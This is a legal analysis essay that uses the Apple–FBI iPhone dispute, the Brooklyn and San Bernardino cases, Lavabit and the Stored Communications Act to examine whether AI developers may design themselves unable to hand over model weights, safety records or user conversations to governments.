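# The Apple–FBI iPhone dispute as a precedent for keeping AI model weights and user data beyond government reach

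## The iPhone dispute and what AI developers hold

The Apple–FBI dispute was a legal conflict in 2015 and 2016 over whether US courts could order Apple to help investigators get into locked iPhones. The dispute became widely known in February 2016, when a federal magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to write software that would let the FBI guess the passcode of a phone used by a gunman in the San Bernardino mass shooting. Apple refused. Six weeks later the FBI got into the phone with an outside company's help and dropped the case, so no court settled whether the California order was lawful. The government relied throughout on the All Writs Act, a 1789 statute that lets federal courts issue orders needed to carry out their other orders, here search warrants.

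AI developers face a similar problem. They hold material that governments want, and they could build some of their systems so that they could not hand it over. Apple had done this only in part with the iPhone. It could no longer read a locked phone, but it could still weaken the lock, and the California case was about whether it had to.

### iOS 8 and the Brooklyn case

Until Apple released iOS 8 in September 2014, it regularly took data off locked iPhones for investigators who had a warrant and a court order. The new version of the iPhone's operating system ended Apple's ability to do so. Geier (2014) reported Apple's statement that it could not bypass a customer's passcode, so it was "not technically feasible" to answer warrants for data on phones running iOS 8. Apple could still read what customers had backed up to iCloud, its online storage service, and handed it over when a warrant required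 it.

A year later, Apple (2015) explained in a brief to a federal court in Brooklyn that iOS 8 protected most of the files on a phone with a key derived from the user's passcode, and that Apple did not know the passcode. On a phone running iOS 7 or earlier, Apple could still extract certain files belonging to its own apps, but not email, calendar entries or anything from other companies' apps. By October 2015, 90 percent of Apple's devices were running iOS 8 or later.

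The Brooklyn case began on October 8, 2015, when prosecutors asked for an order requiring Apple to bypass the lock screen of a phone belonging to Jun Feng, a suspect in a methamphetamine investigation. Apple had complied with many such orders before, but the magistrate judge, James Orenstein, held off signing this one and asked Apple whether the work was feasible and how burdensome it would be. Apple told the court that no judge had asked it that before issuing such an order.

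Feng's phone ran iOS 7, so Apple could probably have done what the prosecutors wanted. Apple conceded in its brief that a single extraction would not cost much, but argued that the cost would grow with the number of requests, that its engineers might have to testify at trials, and that forced extraction without clear legal authority would damage its customers' trust. The Justice Department later said that Apple's willingness had changed, not its technical ability, which was accurate for phones of that age.

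Orenstein refused the government's request on February 29, 2016, holding that the All Writs Act did not authorize it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc. to Assist*, the government appealed, then told the court in April that someone had supplied the passcode. The case ended as moot.

In February 2016, Apple's lawyer sent Orenstein a letter, *Apple All Writs Requests* (Zwillinger, 2016), listing nine requests Apple had received since October besides the one for Feng's phone. They covered twelve devices, at least four of which ran iOS 8 or later. Apple had not agreed to work on any of the twelve.

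### The phone in San Bernardino

On December 2, 2015, Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife, Tashfeen Malik, killed 14 people and injured 22 at the Inland Regional Center in San Bernardino, California. Both died in a shootout with police the same day. The next day, FBI agents with a search warrant found an iPhone 5c in a car. Pluhar (2016), the FBI forensics supervisor on the case, stated that the phone was off when agents seized it, ran iOS 9, and asked for a four-digit passcode when turned on. The phone belonged to Farook's employer, the county's public health department, which did not know the passcode but consented to the search.

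The FBI already had several iCloud backups of the phone, which showed Farook in contact with people he later killed, and call records linking the phone to Malik's, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Ex Parte Application for Order Compelling Apple Inc. to Assist Agents* (2016). But the last backup dated from October 19, more than six weeks before the attack. Agents had also found two of Farook's other mobile devices smashed in a dumpster behind his home. They suspected that he had switched off the backups to hide something, and they wanted to know whom the couple had talked to and where they had gone between the last backup and the attack.

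### How the passcode protected the phone

An iPhone encrypts its files, and unlocking them requires both the passcode and the UID, a random 256-bit number that the manufacturer fuses into the phone's processor. According to Apple's *iOS Security* (2015), no software can read the UID directly and Apple keeps no record of it. When someone types a passcode, the phone runs it and the UID together through a long calculation, and the result unlocks another set of keys that unlock the files. *Cryptography Engineering* (2014), a cryptographer's blog, describes this step as tangling the password with the hardware key.

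Because of the UID, the guessing has to happen on the phone. An investigator who copied the storage chip's data to a supercomputer would lack the UID and would have to search some 10<sup>77</sup> possible numbers for it. Each guess is also slow, because Apple tuned the calculation to take about 80 milliseconds. That figure appears in the 2015 guide, in the edition that Gruber (2016) quoted the day after the California order, and in Apple's current documentation, *Passcodes and passwords*.

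Taking 80 milliseconds to check each guess does little to protect a four-digit code, which has only 10,000 possibilities. Two other features, both separate from the encryption, protected short codes. The first made the user wait after repeated mistakes: one minute after the fifth, five after the sixth, 15 after the seventh and again after the eighth, and an hour after the ninth. Ten guesses therefore required 96 minutes of waiting. The second, which was optional, made the phone permanently destroy the keys to its own data, without warning, after ten wrong codes in a row. Ten guesses have a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a random four-digit code. The FBI could not tell from the outside whether Farook's phone had the erase setting on, but the county had issued it that way and the last backup showed it on.

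The FBI could not replace iOS with a more permissive version on its own. When an iPhone starts, code built permanently into the chip checks that the next piece of software carries Apple's cryptographic signature. That software then checks the next piece, and so on up to the operating system. Producing the signature requires Apple's secret signing key.

Without the delays and the erasure, an investigator could try all ten thousand four-digit codes, at 0.08 seconds each, in 13 minutes and 20 seconds, and on average would find the right one in half that time. Taft (2015) reported in *IBM Lauds Apple iOS 9 Security* that iOS 9 had just made six digits the default, but Farook's phone still used four. Trying all one million six-digit codes would have taken a little over 22 hours.

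| Passcode | Possible codes | Time to try all, at 80 milliseconds each | Time to try all, at 5 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 digits | 10,000 | 13 minutes | 14 hours |
| 6 digits | 1,000,000 | 22 hours | 58 days |
| 6 lowercase letters or digits | about 2.2 billion | 5.5 years | 345 years |

The last column applies to iPhones with the A7 chip or later, which have a separate security processor called the Secure Enclave. In 2015, the Secure Enclave imposed its own five-second wait after a failed guess. The iPhone 5c had the older A6 chip and no Secure Enclave, so only software enforced its waiting periods, and Apple could rewrite that software.

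### What the court ordered

On February 16, 2016, the Justice Department applied for an order under the All Writs Act, and Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym signed it the same day without hearing from Apple. According to Zwillinger, the company had already asked the government for a chance to be heard. The *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2016) required assistance that would accomplish three things.

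Apple was to bypass or disable the erasure function, whether or not it was on. This came first because it was the only barrier that could destroy the evidence. Apple was also to let the FBI submit passcodes electronically, through the phone's port or a wireless connection, so that an agent would not have to tap each one on the screen. At five seconds a code, trying every four-digit code by hand would take 14 hours, and every six-digit code 58 days. Finally, Apple's software was to add no delay between guesses beyond what the hardware imposed. If the phone had kept imposing an hour's wait after every failure from the ninth onward, trying the remaining 9,991 four-digit codes would have taken up to 416 days.

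The FBI would guess the passcode, and Apple would not have to decrypt anything. The order suggested that Apple supply a signed software file that would run from the phone's temporary memory, leave the operating system and user data unaltered, and carry the phone's unique identifier so that it would work only on that phone. Apple could keep the phone and the file at its own premises while agents submitted guesses remotely. It could propose a different technical method if the government agreed. It had to state its costs and had five business days to object that the burden was unreasonable.

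The government thought this a modest request because a judge had approved the search, the phone's owner had consented to it, the phone's user was dead, and writing code was Apple's ordinary business. The legal dispute was over whether a court may order a company to do this kind of work for the government at all, as distinct from handing over something it already has.

### Apple's refusal and the FBI's withdrawal

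Apple published its answer, *A Message to Our Customers* (2016), the same day. The company said it had given the FBI the data Apple held and advice from its engineers. It said it had deliberately put the contents of customers' phones "out of our own reach," and that the FBI now wanted software Apple considered "too dangerous to create." Apple compared that software to a master key for hundreds of millions of locks. According to Roberts's *The U.S. vs. Apple* (2016), the White House replied that it wanted access to a single device.

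The government had the stronger argument about the software file itself. Apple's security guide explains that its signatures can cover a device's identifier, so a file signed for Farook's phone would not have run on anyone else's, and editing the identifier would have invalidated the signature. The software also would not have opened every iPhone, since guessing a long alphanumeric passcode could have taken years. Apple was more persuasive about repeated use. Once its engineers had written the code, they could have quickly signed it again for another phone, and with a dozen devices already in the queue, another request was almost certain.

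No judge had to weigh those points. On March 21, the day before the scheduled hearing, the government asked for a delay because an outside party had shown it a possible way into the phone. Prosecutors told the court on March 28, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Status Report* (2016), that they had accessed the data and no longer needed Apple's help. The next day, Judge Pym (2016) withdrew the order and denied both sides' motions as moot in *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order*. McIntosh (2016), in *US unlocks San Bernardino killer's iPhone*, reports that US attorney Eileen Decker said the government's decision to end the case rested solely on the third party's help.

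The third party was Azimuth Security, an Australian company, according to a Washington Post investigation relayed in *Details on the Unlocking of the San Bernardino Terrorist's iPhone* (Schneier, 2021). For years many people had assumed it was Cellebrite, an Israeli firm. An Azimuth researcher had found a flaw in open-source code that Apple used to let accessories connect through the charging port, and a colleague combined it with other flaws to get into the phone. The FBI had sworn in February that it knew of no other feasible method, a claim that a later inspector general's review put in doubt. The episode also showed that Apple's design kept the government out only until someone found a bug.

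### What an AI developer holds

AI developers train models and usually sell access to them over the internet. A customer's request goes to a data center run by the developer or a cloud company, where the model processes it and returns a reply. Running a trained model on an input to get an output is called inference, and where it happens largely determines who can read the request and the reply.

User conversations are the prompts, files and replies exchanged between a person and an AI service, along with the attached account details. The model usually processes them as readable text on servers the developer controls, and the developer often stores them afterward. A government can therefore ask the developer for them. This makes them more like Farook's iCloud backups, which Apple supplied, than his locked iPhone.

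Safety records document what a developer knows about its models' dangers and misuse. They include evaluation results (such as whether a model helped a tester plan a cyberattack), incident reports, and logs of flagged or banned accounts. Developers keep them in internal systems, where safety staff must be able to read them. A regulator may want these records to judge whether a model is safe to sell, and the police may want them to investigate one account holder.

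Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make up a model. The developer stores them as files on machines it owns or rents, and copies them to the data centers that run the model. Anyone with a copy, the software and enough computing power can run the model too, and the files are easy to copy. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, so they can't withhold them from a government. If a developer keeps its weights private, a government may want them to test the model, use it, or keep it from a rival state.

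A government could make a lawful demand for any of the three, meaning a warrant, subpoena, court order or statutory order that it has legal authority to issue. The question is whether a developer may deliberately build its product so that it cannot comply. This is called inability by design, and iOS 8 is the best-known example. Apple made that change openly, for every customer, before any court had asked about a particular phone running the system, and it continued to answer warrants for data it still held. The FBI could still ask for Apple's help because Apple had kept the signing key. An AI developer that locks itself out of its users' conversations, or gives up sole control of its weights, would have to consider whether a court could order it to rebuild the system to restore its access or control.

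## What the dispute settled in law

The iPhone dispute left almost no binding law. In California, Judge Pym issued her order without hearing Apple and withdrew it before ruling on either side's arguments. In Brooklyn, Judge Orenstein heard both sides and refused the government's request, but a magistrate judge's decision does not bind other judges, and no higher court reviewed it. Much of what people cite from the dispute comes from the lawyers' briefs.

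Higher courts have ruled on simpler kinds of help. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court held that the All Writs Act lets a court order a company to assist a criminal investigation, within limits. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, applied that decision to an Apple device in *USA v. Dontavious Blake* (August 2017). It upheld an order that had required Apple to bypass the lock on an iPad, which the FBI had seized from two people who prostituted underage girls. Apple had complied, but the defendants challenged the order. The judges thought the burden on Apple was small, because an employee only had to plug the iPad into a special computer and copy its data to a thumb drive. Apple did not have to write software.

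### What Apple could and could not do

In the Brooklyn case, Apple could already open the iPhone, although the two iPhone cases are often remembered as ones in which it could not comply. Orenstein (2016) recorded in *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc. to Assist* that Apple had told agents it would unlock the phone if a court lawfully ordered it to, as it had in at least 70 earlier cases. Apple also gave them the technical wording for the order.

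In the San Bernardino case, Apple conceded that it could build the software. The government's main brief, *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Compel* (U.S. Attorney for the Central District of California, 2016), opens with that concession.

Apple's own statements added to the confusion. In 2014 it said that extracting data from iOS 8 phones was not technically feasible, but it later changed this to say that it "will not perform" such extractions. In October 2015 its lawyer told Orenstein that bypassing the passcode on iOS 8 or later would be impossible. Four months later the government proposed removing the limits on passcode guesses on an iOS 9 phone, which would come close to bypassing the passcode, and Apple estimated that the work would take weeks. The courts therefore had to consider whether they had the authority to order the work and whether the burden on Apple was reasonable.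 Neither case involved a company that had made itself wholly unable to comply.

### How close Apple was to the crime

Under the All Writs Act, an order must be "necessary or appropriate" to the court's work and "agreeable to the usages and principles of law." In the New York Telephone case, FBI agents investigating illegal gambling had court permission to record the numbers suspects dialed, using a device called a pen register. The company explained how to install one but refused to provide the spare lines that would have let agents do it unnoticed. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a judge could order the company to help. The Court considered how far removed the company was from the case, whether the burden was unreasonable, and whether the FBI needed the help.

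The government argued that Apple was closer to this case than the telephone company had been to its own. Apple controls what software an iPhone will run, licenses the operating system instead of selling it, and sends updates for years. It had exchanged data with Farook's phone as late as October 2015. The government added that Apple, unlike the telephone company, had designed the barrier that was keeping investigators out.

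In a reply brief five days later, Apple (2016) argued that it did not own or possess the phone, and that the San Bernardino crime had ended months earlier, whereas the gamblers had still been using the telephone company's lines. It said that under the government's theory, any continuing connection between a manufacturer and a customer would tie them together forever.

Orenstein had reached a similar view in Brooklyn. He noted that the license barred Feng from reselling Apple's software, but Feng's crime was selling methamphetamine. If a software license were enough to tie a company to a case, he reasoned, the closeness requirement would soon mean nothing, because so many consumer products would contain licensed software. He also distinguished refusing to help from obstructing, since the telephone company had kept agents off its property, while Apple was doing nothing to stop them from searching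 the phone themselves.

An AI developer would probably find this factor harder to win, because a user who plans a crime with a model on its servers is using the developer's facilities, much as the gamblers used the telephone company's.

### How heavy the burden was

Apple estimated that six to ten employees would need two to four weeks to write the software, or 12 to 40 person-weeks. The government replied that Apple had more than 100,000 employees, took in over $200 billion a year, and could recover its reasonable costs. The government's argument was much stronger on labor alone.

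Apple also objected that no court had ever used the All Writs Act to make a company write software for the government. The government cited Mountain Bell, a 1980 decision by the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal judges in California. In that case, a court had ordered a telephone company to program twelve computers to trace calls to one number. The Ninth Circuit upheld the order despite the company's complaints that the work tied up key staff, raised the risk of malfunctions and would damage its relationship with customers.

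Apple replied that this "programming" had consisted of a technician typing on a teletypewriter, which took less than a minute in a similar 1979 case. The telephone companies also already used call tracing for their own purposes, such as finding faults and identifying nuisance callers. Apple was right that those companies switched on something they had, while Apple would have had to design, test and validate something new. The Ninth Circuit had also warned that its holding was narrow. But Mountain Bell weakens two of Apple's broader claims: that a court can never order a company to program, and that a loss of customer trust is enough to excuse a company from complying.

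The two sides also disagreed about whether the court should consider later requests. Apple argued that other agencies would ask for the same software, and FBI Director James Comey had told Congress that the bureau would of course return to the courts. The government pointed out that in 1977 the Supreme Court had expected more pen register orders but weighed only the one before it. Apple responded by citing Ninth Circuit decisions that took account of wider risks, including Mountain Bell, where the judges considered the effect of one trace together with other traces.

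Orenstein accepted that the government would have won on this factor if only Apple's direct, unreimbursed costs mattered, but he thought that test too narrow. The Supreme Court had noted that pen registers were not "offensive" to the telephone company, which used them itself, and this would have been irrelevant if only money counted. Apple did not bypass its own locks in the ordinary course of business, and it had decided that protecting customers' data was part of what kind of company it wanted to be. Orenstein counted making Apple act against that decision as a burden in itself, along with the 70 past orders and the dozen pending cases.

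Orenstein also asked the government whether a court could force a drug company to supply lethal injection drugs against its conscience. The government had no ready answer at first and later wrote that the answer would depend on the law and facts. He took this as a sign that the government's theory had no clear limit.

The government complained more generally that Apple had created the burden itself by designing "warrant-proof" phones. Apple replied that it had strengthened security to stop criminals, and that none of its 627 US advertisements since October 2014 had promoted the ability to block police. That was a fair answer about advertising, but Apple's 2014 statement about iOS 8 had contrasted the company with its competitors, which customers could reasonably read as a selling point.

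For inability by design, the more important question is whether deliberately choosing such a design should count against a company at all. The government thought it should, but Orenstein disagreed because Congress had left manufacturers free to choose their security features. No higher court decided the question.

Apple also feared that foreign governments would demand the same software. The government replied that this pressure came from Apple's choice to do business abroad, and that a US court's order could neither create nor remove it. That reply has some legal merit, since no court had previously treated foreign demands as a burden under the Act. It is weaker as a prediction, because a foreign government would find it easier to ask for a tool that already existed.

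### Whether the FBI needed Apple

The government had to show that it needed Apple's help, but the two sides disagreed about how strict that requirement was. Apple read New York Telephone to require that the government have no conceivable way to search the phone without Apple. The government relied on the statute's words "necessary or appropriate" and said that in the 1977 case the FBI had not first asked every other federal agency for ideas. It also argued that it would meet any standard, because the FBI could not get into the phone without software that only Apple could sign.

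Apple had suggested that the FBI caused its own problem. After the attack, agents had the password to Farook's iCloud account changed so that they could read the old backups quickly, and Apple said this ruled out getting a new backup from the phone. The government's response was persuasive. Agents had found the phone switched off, and FBI tests showed that an iPhone in that state would not back itself up until someone entered the passcode. A backup would also have left out some data, such as the phone's record of recent typing.

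In Brooklyn, the government told Orenstein that it could not open Feng's phone without Apple. Three months earlier, prosecutors in another case in the same district had written that Homeland Security had a tool for overriding iPhone passcodes. When Orenstein asked about this, the government said that the tool worked on some devices and risked erasing Feng's data. Orenstein found that the government's statements were unreliable because they conflicted, and that it had not proved it needed Apple's help.

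The San Bernardino claim looked stronger in 2016 than it did after the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements Concerning its Capabilities* (2018) showed how incomplete the FBI's search for a way into the phone had been. The unit that examined devices for criminal cases led the search. One of its senior engineers informally asked colleagues whether they had a way in, but nobody recorded whom he asked. The unit did not ask its partners to check with outside vendors.

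A separate FBI unit, which used classified techniques, had close ties to such vendors. Its chief told investigators that nobody asked him for help before a managers' meeting on February 11, 2016, five days before the government went to court. He then started calling vendors. He knew that one of them had finished almost 90 percent of a method for phones like Farook's and then set the work aside. He said the vendor made it a priority at his request. The vendor offered a possible solution on March 16 and demonstrated it to FBI leaders on March 20. The next day, the government asked to postpone the hearing.

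The Inspector General concluded that the FBI's statements to Congress and the court were accurate when made, because the bureau had no working way to unlock the phone in February. It also found that prosecutors and FBI leaders should have known about the nearly finished method before deciding whether to take Apple to court. The chief of the criminal unit admitted he was frustrated that the case could not continue, and asked his colleague why he had brought in the vendor. The FBI disputed part of this account, saying the vendor had developed the method on its own and nothing had delayed it.

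The practical lesson for a company facing a similar order is to make the government prove that it has looked for another way in. Judge Pym issued the original order on the government's sworn account alone, and a judge who knew about the vendor would have had good reason to wait a month.

### Whether Congress had already decided

Orenstein refused mainly because he held that the All Writs Act did not authorize the order at all, regardless of these factors. He based this partly on another statute, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA), which requires telecommunications carriers to build their networks so that they can carry out court-authorized wiretaps and similar surveillance.

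Congress limited that duty. CALEA does not let agencies require or forbid a particular design, and it exempts "information services," which include electronic messaging. A carrier does not have to decrypt a customer's communication, or ensure that the government can, unless it supplied the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. A carrier that gives customers strong encryption and keeps no key therefore has no duty under CALEA to break it. When Congress was considering the bill, Louis Freeh, then the FBI director, testified that it would only require companies to hand over the data as they had it, and that if the data was encrypted, "that is my problem."

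This encryption clause is the strongest support for inability by design in either case, but it covers carriers and communications, and Farook's phone was neither. Apple argued that if even carriers, which have the heaviest duties, need not create a way to decrypt, a company Congress had exempted could hardly be required to do more. The government replied that CALEA governs live interception over networks and that its limits apply only to powers granted by CALEA itself, not to a court acting under a different statute.

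Orenstein thought the distinction between live and stored data was irrelevant, because Congress had regulated both in several statutes. It had expressly required private companies to help with wiretaps and pen registers but had imposed no similar duty for ordinary search warrants. He thought the omission implied a prohibition, though he called this "a close call."

Orenstein was more confident of a broader argument. He reasoned that the All Writs Act fills gaps Congress did not foresee, so a court cannot use it to grant a power Congress has considered and declined to give. Officials had discussed expanding CALEA for years, and on October 8, 2015, the day prosecutors filed the Brooklyn request, Comey told the Senate that the administration was not seeking legislation. Orenstein argued that, on the government's reading, a court could issue the kind of order prosecutors wanted even if every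 member of Congress had voted against a bill authorizing it, because Congress would have rejected the power without banning it.

The government had a good reply in *FTC v. Dean Foods* (1966), where the Supreme Court refused to infer anything from Congress's failure to pass bills on a related power, and said that passing them would not have changed what the All Writs Act already allowed. Orenstein did not discuss that case. Apple tried to distinguish it as a dispute about a federal agency's powers, but that does not fully answer what the Court said about the Act. The Eleventh Circuit later took a view closer to the government's in *USA v. Dontavious Blake*, finding that the Act could apply to an order involving an iPad because no statute expressly permitted or prohibited it.

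Even if Orenstein was right, his reasoning protects companies only until Congress acts. He offered no opinion on whether the government should have the power to make Apple unlock phones, and said legislators should decide.

### Whether the order compelled speech

Apple also argued that the California order violated the First Amendment. Courts have treated computer code as a form of expression, and the government generally cannot force people to express views they reject. Apple said the order would make it write code that contradicted its position on security and privacy.

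The government answered that the legal system often makes people say things they would rather not, as when a witness testifies under subpoena. It argued that the order did not dictate any message, since Apple could write the code however it liked as long as it worked, and nobody outside Apple would see it. It also cited *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), in which the Supreme Court let Congress require law schools to host military recruiters despite the schools' objections to military policy, because any effect on the schools' speech was incidental to a rule about conduct. The government argued that removing a limit on passcode guesses was also conduct.

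The government had the stronger case on the code itself, because a counter that stops after ten wrong guesses expresses very little. Apple's best argument concerned the signature. Apple vouches for software by signing it, and the order would have made Apple vouch for something it considered dangerous. Even so, only one phone, in Apple's own building, would have read that signature. Apple also claimed that the order denied it due process, but the government replied that Apple was getting ample process in court.

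No judge ruled on either claim, and Orenstein decided the Brooklyn case on the statute alone. The speech argument could matter more for AI, because an order to retrain a model to give the public different answers would affect expression far more directly than an order to remove a passcode limit.

### Footnote 9 and the Lavabit case

Under the California order, Apple would modify the iPhone software itself and keep its source code and signing key. In footnote 9 of its March 2016 brief, the government said it had not asked for the code and key, which the FBI would need to modify the software, because it thought Apple would like that even less. It added that if Apple preferred to hand them over, doing so might take less of its programmers' time.

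Apple called this an implicit threat with "catastrophic security implications." The government's brief supports the concern, describing the source code and signature elsewhere as "the keys to the kingdom." The footnote also shows a weakness in measuring burden by labor. Copying Apple's signing key takes almost no work, but whoever has it can make software that any iPhone will accept.

As support, the government cited *In re: Under Seal* (Agee, 2014), a case about Lavabit, a small encrypted email service with more than 400,000 users. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, decided the case. In June 2013, a magistrate judge authorized the FBI to collect data about one customer's email traffic, such as addresses and login times, but not the content of messages. Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, led agents to believe that he could decrypt the data but would not, because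 he did not want to defeat his own system.

The government then obtained a warrant for Lavabit's encryption keys. Lavabit had only five pairs of keys for all its customers, one for each email protocol it supported, so giving up one pair could expose everyone who used that protocol. The trial judge found it reasonable to expect that the government would not collect other customers' data, even though the keys would make that possible. He ordered Levison to hand over the keys by August 2. Levison gave the FBI an 11-page printout of them in tiny, largely illegible type. The judge imposed a penalty of $5,000 a day, and two days later Levison provided the keys and shut down the company.

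The Fourth Circuit upheld the contempt ruling because Lavabit had raised its main argument too late. Lavabit argued on appeal that the statute behind the original order did not require it to give up its keys, but it had never made that argument to the trial judge. Levison had told the trial judge only that turning over the keys would compromise all of his network's secure communications, and the appeals judges did not consider that a challenge to the court's authority. They declined to decide whether the statute covered the keys.

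Lavabit is therefore a weak precedent for a court's power to demand a company's master secret, a limit the government did not mention when it cited the case in its footnote. The case shows that a judge may be willing to order such a disclosure, and that a company can lose its best argument by waiting until the appeal to raise it.

### When inability is a defense

Courts usually enforce orders like these through civil contempt, which means fines or jail that end when the person complies. Because the purpose is to make someone act, a person who cannot act has a defense. In *United States v. Rylander* (1983), the Supreme Court confirmed this defense but required the person to produce evidence that they cannot comply now. It also held that a person cannot use the contempt hearing to reargue whether the original order was justified. A company that cannot comply should therefore prove it when it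 first contests the order.

An unsupported claim of being unable to comply does not excuse someone from an All Writs Act order. In *U.S. v. Apple MacPro Computer* (2017), an appeals court upheld a contempt ruling against a man who had not decrypted his hard drives as ordered. He said he had forgotten the passwords, but the judge did not believe him.

A company that makes itself unable to comply after an order arrives cannot use that inability as a defense, and destroying evidence to do so can be a crime. As Orenstein noted, online service providers must preserve records they hold even before a court order, if the government asks them to while it seeks one.

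A company is in a much better position if it was already unable to comply before any demand arrived. No general US law requires companies to keep data or keys in case an investigator wants them later. But courts are suspicious of people who make themselves unable to comply because they expect a particular claim. In *In re Lawrence* (2002), a man had moved millions of dollars into an offshore trust about two months before he lost an arbitration worth $20.4 million. The Eleventh Circuit rejected his argument that he could not bring the money back, partly because he had created the problem himself. In *FTC v. Affordable Media* (1999), the Ninth Circuit doubted that a couple could excuse their failure to comply by pointing to an offshore trust designed to put their money beyond the reach of US courts, but it did not settle the point because it found that they still controlled the money.

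iOS 8 differs from those trusts in important ways. Apple made the change for every customer, it had a security purpose apart from any lawsuit, and Apple owed nobody a duty to keep access to their phones. An AI developer that made a similar change openly and for all users would have a good argument. A developer that locked itself out shortly before an expected subpoena, or secretly kept a way back in, would look more like Lawrence. None of the iPhone cases tested where the line falls.

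The defense also excuses a company only from what it cannot do. Apple could not read Farook's phone, so the FBI asked it to weaken the phone's passcode protections instead. In its March 2016 brief, the government noted reports that Apple was redesigning the iPhone to prevent compliance with similar orders. It argued that Apple could hardly complain about the burden of many future orders if it was making compliance impossible. It did not claim that the redesign would be illegal.

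The table compares what investigators might demand from a company under the laws at issue in these cases. Other laws could give governments more power, such as the US Defense Production Act or the surveillance law Britain used to order Apple to provide access to encrypted backups.

| Demand | Example | What these cases say |
|---|---|---|
| Existing data | Farook's iCloud backups, Feng's phone, the iPad in *Blake* | Apple accepted that it had to hand over data it held. For locked devices that Apple could already open, the Eleventh Circuit upheld an order and Orenstein refused one. |
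| A company-held secret | Lavabit's encryption keys, Apple's signing key | The Fourth Circuit upheld contempt against Lavabit but did not decide whether the law allowed the demand. The government never formally asked for Apple's key. |
| New software | The tool for guessing Farook's passcode | Judge Pym ordered it, then withdrew the order without ruling on Apple's objections. Mountain Bell allowed an order to program existing equipment, which involved much less work. |
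| A changed product | A future iPhone with weaker encryption | The government did not ask for this. CALEA gives agencies no power to require or forbid a design, and Orenstein thought it left manufacturers free to choose their own security. |

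## Answering a government demand for AI conversations

In 2016, Apple refused to weaken the lock on Farook's phone but handed over his iCloud backups, because it could read them. Most AI developers can read their users' conversations too, so their lawyers can rarely answer a demand by saying that the company is unable to comply. Instead, they have to check that the government used the right legal instrument, hold the government to what that instrument allows, and find out whether they may tell the user.

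### What each instrument can obtain

The main US law on these demands is the Stored Communications Act (SCA), which Congress passed in 1986 with early email and computer storage companies in mind. The SCA generally forbids such companies from disclosing what their customers write and store, and sets out how the government can compel disclosure. It treats the contents of a communication differently from records about the customer. For an AI service, the contents would be prompts, files and replies, and the records would include the customer's name, email address and payments.

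| Instrument | Who approves it | What it can obtain | Can the company tell the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | A prosecutor, grand jury or agency, usually without a judge | Basic account details | Yes, unless a judge orders secrecy |
| SCA court order | A judge, if specific facts suggest the records matter to an investigation | Other account records | Yes, unless a judge orders secrecy |
| Warrant | A judge, on probable cause | Conversations and files, as well as records | Yes, unless a judge orders secrecy |
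| National security letter | A senior FBI official, without a judge | Limited information about who the user is | Usually not |
| Foreign intelligence order or directive | A special court, which approves either a single target or general rules for surveillance of foreigners abroad | Conversations and records | No |

The table describes current practice, which is stricter than the SCA. The 1986 text lets the government obtain some contents without a warrant, such as messages more than 180 days old, if it notifies the customer. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, held that the government needs a warrant for the contents of email and that the SCA is unconstitutional where it allows otherwise. Courts elsewhere don't have to follow *Warshak*, but large technology companies now insist on a warrant nationwide.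 *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (Pell and Salgado, 2026) calls for Congress to write a single warrant rule into the statute.

Under a policy for government requests that took effect on January 1, 2026, OpenAI (2025) requires a warrant or its equivalent for contents and accepts a subpoena or court order for other data. According to *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026), the policy of xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, lists subpoenas, court orders and warrants as acceptable but does not require a warrant for contents.

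A court order is not always enough even for records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police had used one to get 127 days of a suspect's phone location data, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment*. The Supreme Court held that they generally needed a warrant.

### Whether the SCA covers chatbots

The SCA covers companies that let users send and receive electronic communications, and companies that store or process data for the public. Pfefferkorn argues that AI developers are at least one of these. For more than 20 years, courts have treated the traffic between a person's browser and a website as electronic communication, even though only a computer answers, and they have treated search queries as the contents of communications. Typing a prompt is very similar. Pell and Salgado reach the same conclusion from the law's history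 in Congress. Experts on a 2026 panel, described in the law firm Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, also thought the SCA likely covers many chatbots, but they warned that a user's privacy claim weakens when plug-ins from other companies can see the data.

Opponents can point to the wording of the SCA, which protects stored and processed data when the company holds the data solely to provide storage and processing services and has no authority to read it for other purposes. A developer that trains new models on its users' conversations fits that description poorly.

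On December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, ruled that OpenAI had not shown that the SCA covers ChatGPT. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) describes the case, in which victims' families and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI over a shooting that killed eight people in February. OpenAI had cited the SCA as one reason to keep the shooter's chat logs secret, but Corley ordered the release of most of them on December 8. Her decision falls short of a ruling that the SCA does not apply, because OpenAI had the burden of proof and the dispute was about sealing court papers. Still, a developer cannot assume that the SCA covers it.

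If courts excluded chatbots from the SCA, police would probably still need a warrant under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. The government could argue that users give up their privacy by sharing their words with a company, but Warshak rejected that argument for email. Best Lawyers, a legal directory, argues that a prompt is content in the same sense. Private parties would gain more from exclusion, because the SCA is the main law that stops them from demanding contents directly from a provider. The government could also lose from exclusion because, as Pervaiz (2026) explains, the SCA's definitions shape Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and the CLOUD Act, which governs demands for data held abroad.

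### What developers keep

A developer can hand over only the conversations it has kept. In late 2025, OpenAI said it kept saved chats until the user deleted them and then removed them within 30 days. Under consumer terms announced in August 2025, Anthropic keeps conversations for up to five years if the user allows training on them and for 30 days if not. It keeps conversations flagged as violating its rules for longer. In 2025, Google kept Gemini chats for 18 months by default. If human reviewers had seen a chat, Google kept it for up to three years, even if the user deleted it.

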